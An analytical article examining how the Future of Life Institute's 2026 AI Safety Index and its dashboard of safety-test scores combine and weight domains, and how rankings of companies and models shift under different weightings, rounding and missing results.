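| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, external testing before release |
| Current Harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, user privacy, military use |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | Identifying and treating risks |
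| Existential Safety | 4 | Plans for controlling very capable systems |
| Governance and Accountability | 4 | Company structure, protection of whistleblowers |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Publishing system prompts, reporting incidents |

Seven experts reviewed the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in each domain against absolute standards, although not every expert graded every domain. The Future of Life Institute converted the letters to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. It averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores. Anthropic came first with 2.66, OpenAI second with 2.28 and Google DeepMind third with 2.01.

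Because the standards are absolute, adding a company should not change the other companies' scores, whereas it can under min-max scaling or a Borda count. Each domain counts for a sixth of the overall score, however many indicators it contains. If a reviewer weighted all indicators within a domain equally, each of the four on existential safety would count for 1/24 of the overall score and each of the ten on information sharing for 1/60.

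The Future of Life Institute let reviewers choose their own weights within each domain, and it keeps their individual grades confidential. It acknowledges a tension between using experts' judgement and keeping the grading consistent. A domain grade therefore combines evidence about the company with the preferences of several reviewers, and a reader can't separate the two.

One of these hidden choices greatly affects developers that publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The French company Mistral, which came last with 0.33, objected that the index penalises open-source efforts. It said in a statement quoted in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that open weights let businesses build in the safety controls they need.

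The index's indicator on fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) treats the release of model weights as a danger, because users can then remove the model's safeguards. Its privacy indicator treats the release as a benefit, because customers can run the model on their own computers. The index does not fix how much each indicator counts, so each reviewer decided which effect mattered more. Mistral also had weak benchmark results and no published safety framework, so openness alone does not explain its last place.

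### What the letter grades can settle

The report publishes the overall scores as numbers but the domain scores only as letters.

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current Harms | B- | C | C |
| Safety Frameworks | B- | C+ | C |
| Existential Safety | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and Accountability | B | C | C- |
| Information Sharing | B+ | B- | B- |

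The letters appear to be rounded down, so two scores with the same letter can differ by almost 0.4. Anthropic's 2.66 is listed as a C+ (2.3), although it is much closer to a B- (2.7). Converting the domain letters back to numbers gives averages of 2.55, 2.10 and 1.95, all lower than the published scores.

According to the report, Anthropic leads in five domains and OpenAI leads in Risk Assessment, so neither dominates the other. Google DeepMind doesn't have a higher letter grade than Anthropic or OpenAI in any domain, but it could be slightly ahead where the grades are the same. The letter grades alone don't prove that either company dominates it.

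Anthropic and OpenAI both have a C+ in Risk Assessment, so OpenAI's lead there is less than 0.4. If the other five domains share the remaining weight equally, a reader would have to give Risk Assessment more than about 57% of the weight to rank OpenAI above Anthropic. Ranking by the lowest domain gives the same order as the overall scores, because Existential Safety is the weakest domain for all three companies. The other six companies all have an F in that domain, so we can't rank them by letter grade.

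### Reweighting the dashboard's risk tests

The dashboard's results can be compared more exactly because the index's appendix lists the individual test scores as of May 2026. The table shows the flagship models of the three leading companies, plus xAI's Grok 4.3, which had the third-best average. Newer models have since replaced some of them. Lower scores are safer, so a model's worst test is the one with its highest score.

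| Test | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Grok 4.3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Red Teaming | 44.5 | 41.5 | 90.1 | 68.0 |
| Virology refusal | 42.3 | 84.0 | 43.9 | 99.5 |
| Miscalibration | 28.1 | 41.9 | 42.5 | 50.3 |
| MASK | 17.1 | 9.9 | 48.3 | 53.8 |
| Machiavelli | 56.0 | 52.0 | 53.7 | 55.7 |
| TextQuests Harm | 20.8 | 24.4 | 3.9 | 18.8 |
| Average | 34.8 | 42.3 | 47.1 | 57.7 |
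| Worst test | 56.0 | 84.0 | 90.1 | 99.5 |

We calculated the following comparisons from these scores, and neither organisation has published them. Neither model dominates the other in any of the six pairs. The next table shows how often the first model in each pair has the better weighted average if every set of weights is equally likely.

| Pair | Tests each model leads | First model ahead |
|---|---|---|
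| Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 | 3 and 3 | 91% |
| Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 | 4 and 2 | 95% |
| Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 and 2 | Over 99.9% |
| GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 | 4 and 2 | 65% |
| GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 and 1 | 99.9% |
| Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 and 1 | 91% |

Two models can be incomparable without being close. Gemini 3.1 Pro beats Opus 4.7 only on Machiavelli, by 0.3 points, and on TextQuests Harm, by 2.0. Those two tests would together need at least 92% of the total weight for Gemini to rank higher. The choice between GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 depends more on the weights, because GPT-5.5 is far better on Agent Red Teaming and MASK, while Grok is far better on virology refusal and TextQuests Harm.

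As in the earlier examples, uniform random weights can make a lead look more secure than it is. Opus 4.7's average is 7.5 points higher than GPT-5.5's, but most of that lead comes from the virology test, where Opus 4.7 scores 41.7 points higher. Without virology, the lead falls to 0.6 points, and if MASK is also counted twice, GPT-5.5 comes first.

A reader could have good reasons to leave virology out. The Future of Life Institute notes that expert help with virology is useful for beneficial research as well as for misuse. A laboratory that needs such help might even want the model to answer these questions, and so prefer a worse score on this criterion. That would violate the usual assumption that every decision maker prefers a better score on every criterion.

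Virology also has the widest spread of scores among the seven models with complete results, which increases its influence on the average. The spread is 57.7 points, compared with 14.1 for Machiavelli. Min-max scaling makes the spreads equal but does not change the order of the seven averages.

Ranking the seven models by their worst test gives the same order as the averages, except that the last two, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Mistral Large, tie at 100. This is good evidence that the order doesn't depend on letting good results on some tests make up for bad results on others. But ranking by worst test requires assuming that 56 on Machiavelli is as bad as 56 on virology refusal, and nothing about the tests supports that.

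In three of the 21 pairs of the seven models, one model dominates the other. GPT-5.5 dominates DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both dominate Mistral Large. If the six tests were independent, we would expect less than one such pair. Some of the leads are tiny, though. Grok 4.3 beats Mistral Large on Agent Red Teaming by only 0.8 points, so a small measurement error could remove that dominance.

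The recomputed case also shows that rating a model differs from rating a company. Grok 4.3 is safer than Gemini 3.1 Pro on five of the six tests, yet xAI scored 0.65 on the AI Safety Index and Google DeepMind scored 2.01. Reviewers criticised xAI over gaps in its risk assessments and over reports that people had used Grok to create sexual images of minors. A buyer choosing a model for a narrow task may care mostly about the test scores, while an investor or regulator may care more about how the company behaves. Averaging the two rankings would count the dashboard's tests twice, because they are also one of the nine indicators the index uses for Current Harms.

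### Missing results

A plain average is hard to interpret when a model has not taken every test. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max-Preview has no score for Agent Red Teaming, so its listed average of 56.3 covers only five tests. Lower scores are better, so this puts it ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which averages 57.7 over six. But on the five tests both models took, Gemini leads with 55.6. Qwen would need to score below 64.5 on the missing test to stay ahead over all six, and only Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 scored that low.

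Another average in the same appendix seems to leave out a score without any note. HELM Safety, a Stanford collection of five safety tests, scores models from 0 to 1, with higher scores being safer. Gemini 3.1 Pro has 0.00 on BBQ, a test of social bias, but its listed average of 0.87 matches the average of its other four scores. Including the zero would lower the average to 0.70 and move Gemini from joint fourth to seventh of the eight models listed. Mistral Large's average does include its BBQ score of 0.14.

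Leaving out the zero may be justified, because BBQ requires an exact match with the correct answer and a model could score zero by using the wrong format. But readers who see only the average cannot judge this, and they might reasonably disagree about whether to exclude a zero when a model ignores the required format.

### What readers need to apply their own preferences

A ranking should publish at least its raw scores on each criterion, because readers can't recover them from an average. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), a scoring sheet for companies' safety frameworks, lists both a score and a weight for every criterion. For example, half of the score for classifying known risks depends on how well a company covers those risks, and the other half on whether it justifies leaving any out. Anthropic and OpenAI score 50% on coverage, and Google DeepMind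 scores 25%. All three score 10% on justifying exclusions, so a reader who cares only about that criterion can see that they tie.

Readers could repeat this exercise across domains only if the 2026 index published its numerical domain scores. Publishing the spread of the reviewers' grades, even without names, would also help. Z.ai scored 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud 0.87. If five reviewers graded a domain and one of them raised Alibaba Cloud's grade by one step of 0.3, its overall score would rise by 0.01, the gap between the two companies.

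A composite score can have error bars. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes a 90% confidence interval for each model's score on its capabilities index. OpenAI's o1 scores 142.7, with an interval from 140.9 to 143.7, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 144.6, with an interval from 142.6 to 147.3. The intervals overlap, so the order of these two models is uncertain. But a reader who wants to change the weights needs error bars for each test, because an interval for the total applies only to the original weights. With error bars for each test, we could tell whether Gemini 3.1 Pro's 0.3-point lead over Opus 4.7 on Machiavelli is real or due to chance.

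Reviewers' grades in the AI Safety Index are also uncertain because they rely mainly on public information and what companies choose to disclose, and a larger sample would not reduce this uncertainty. The Future of Life Institute received survey responses from only five of the nine companies and says it can't independently verify companies' claims. A low grade can therefore mean poor safety practices or just poor disclosure. Readers who care about practices would want to discount a low grade for this reason, unless they also value transparency for its own sake.

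Finally, readers need to know what the ends of each scale mean before they can choose sensible weights. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% reduce safety to pass or fail rates and ignore how severe the failures are. Halving a toxicity score, for example, does not necessarily halve the harm. On the dashboard, moving from 20 to 10 on TextQuests Harm counts as much as moving from 20 to 10 on virology refusal, although the first concerns conduct in a game and the second could affect real biological risks.
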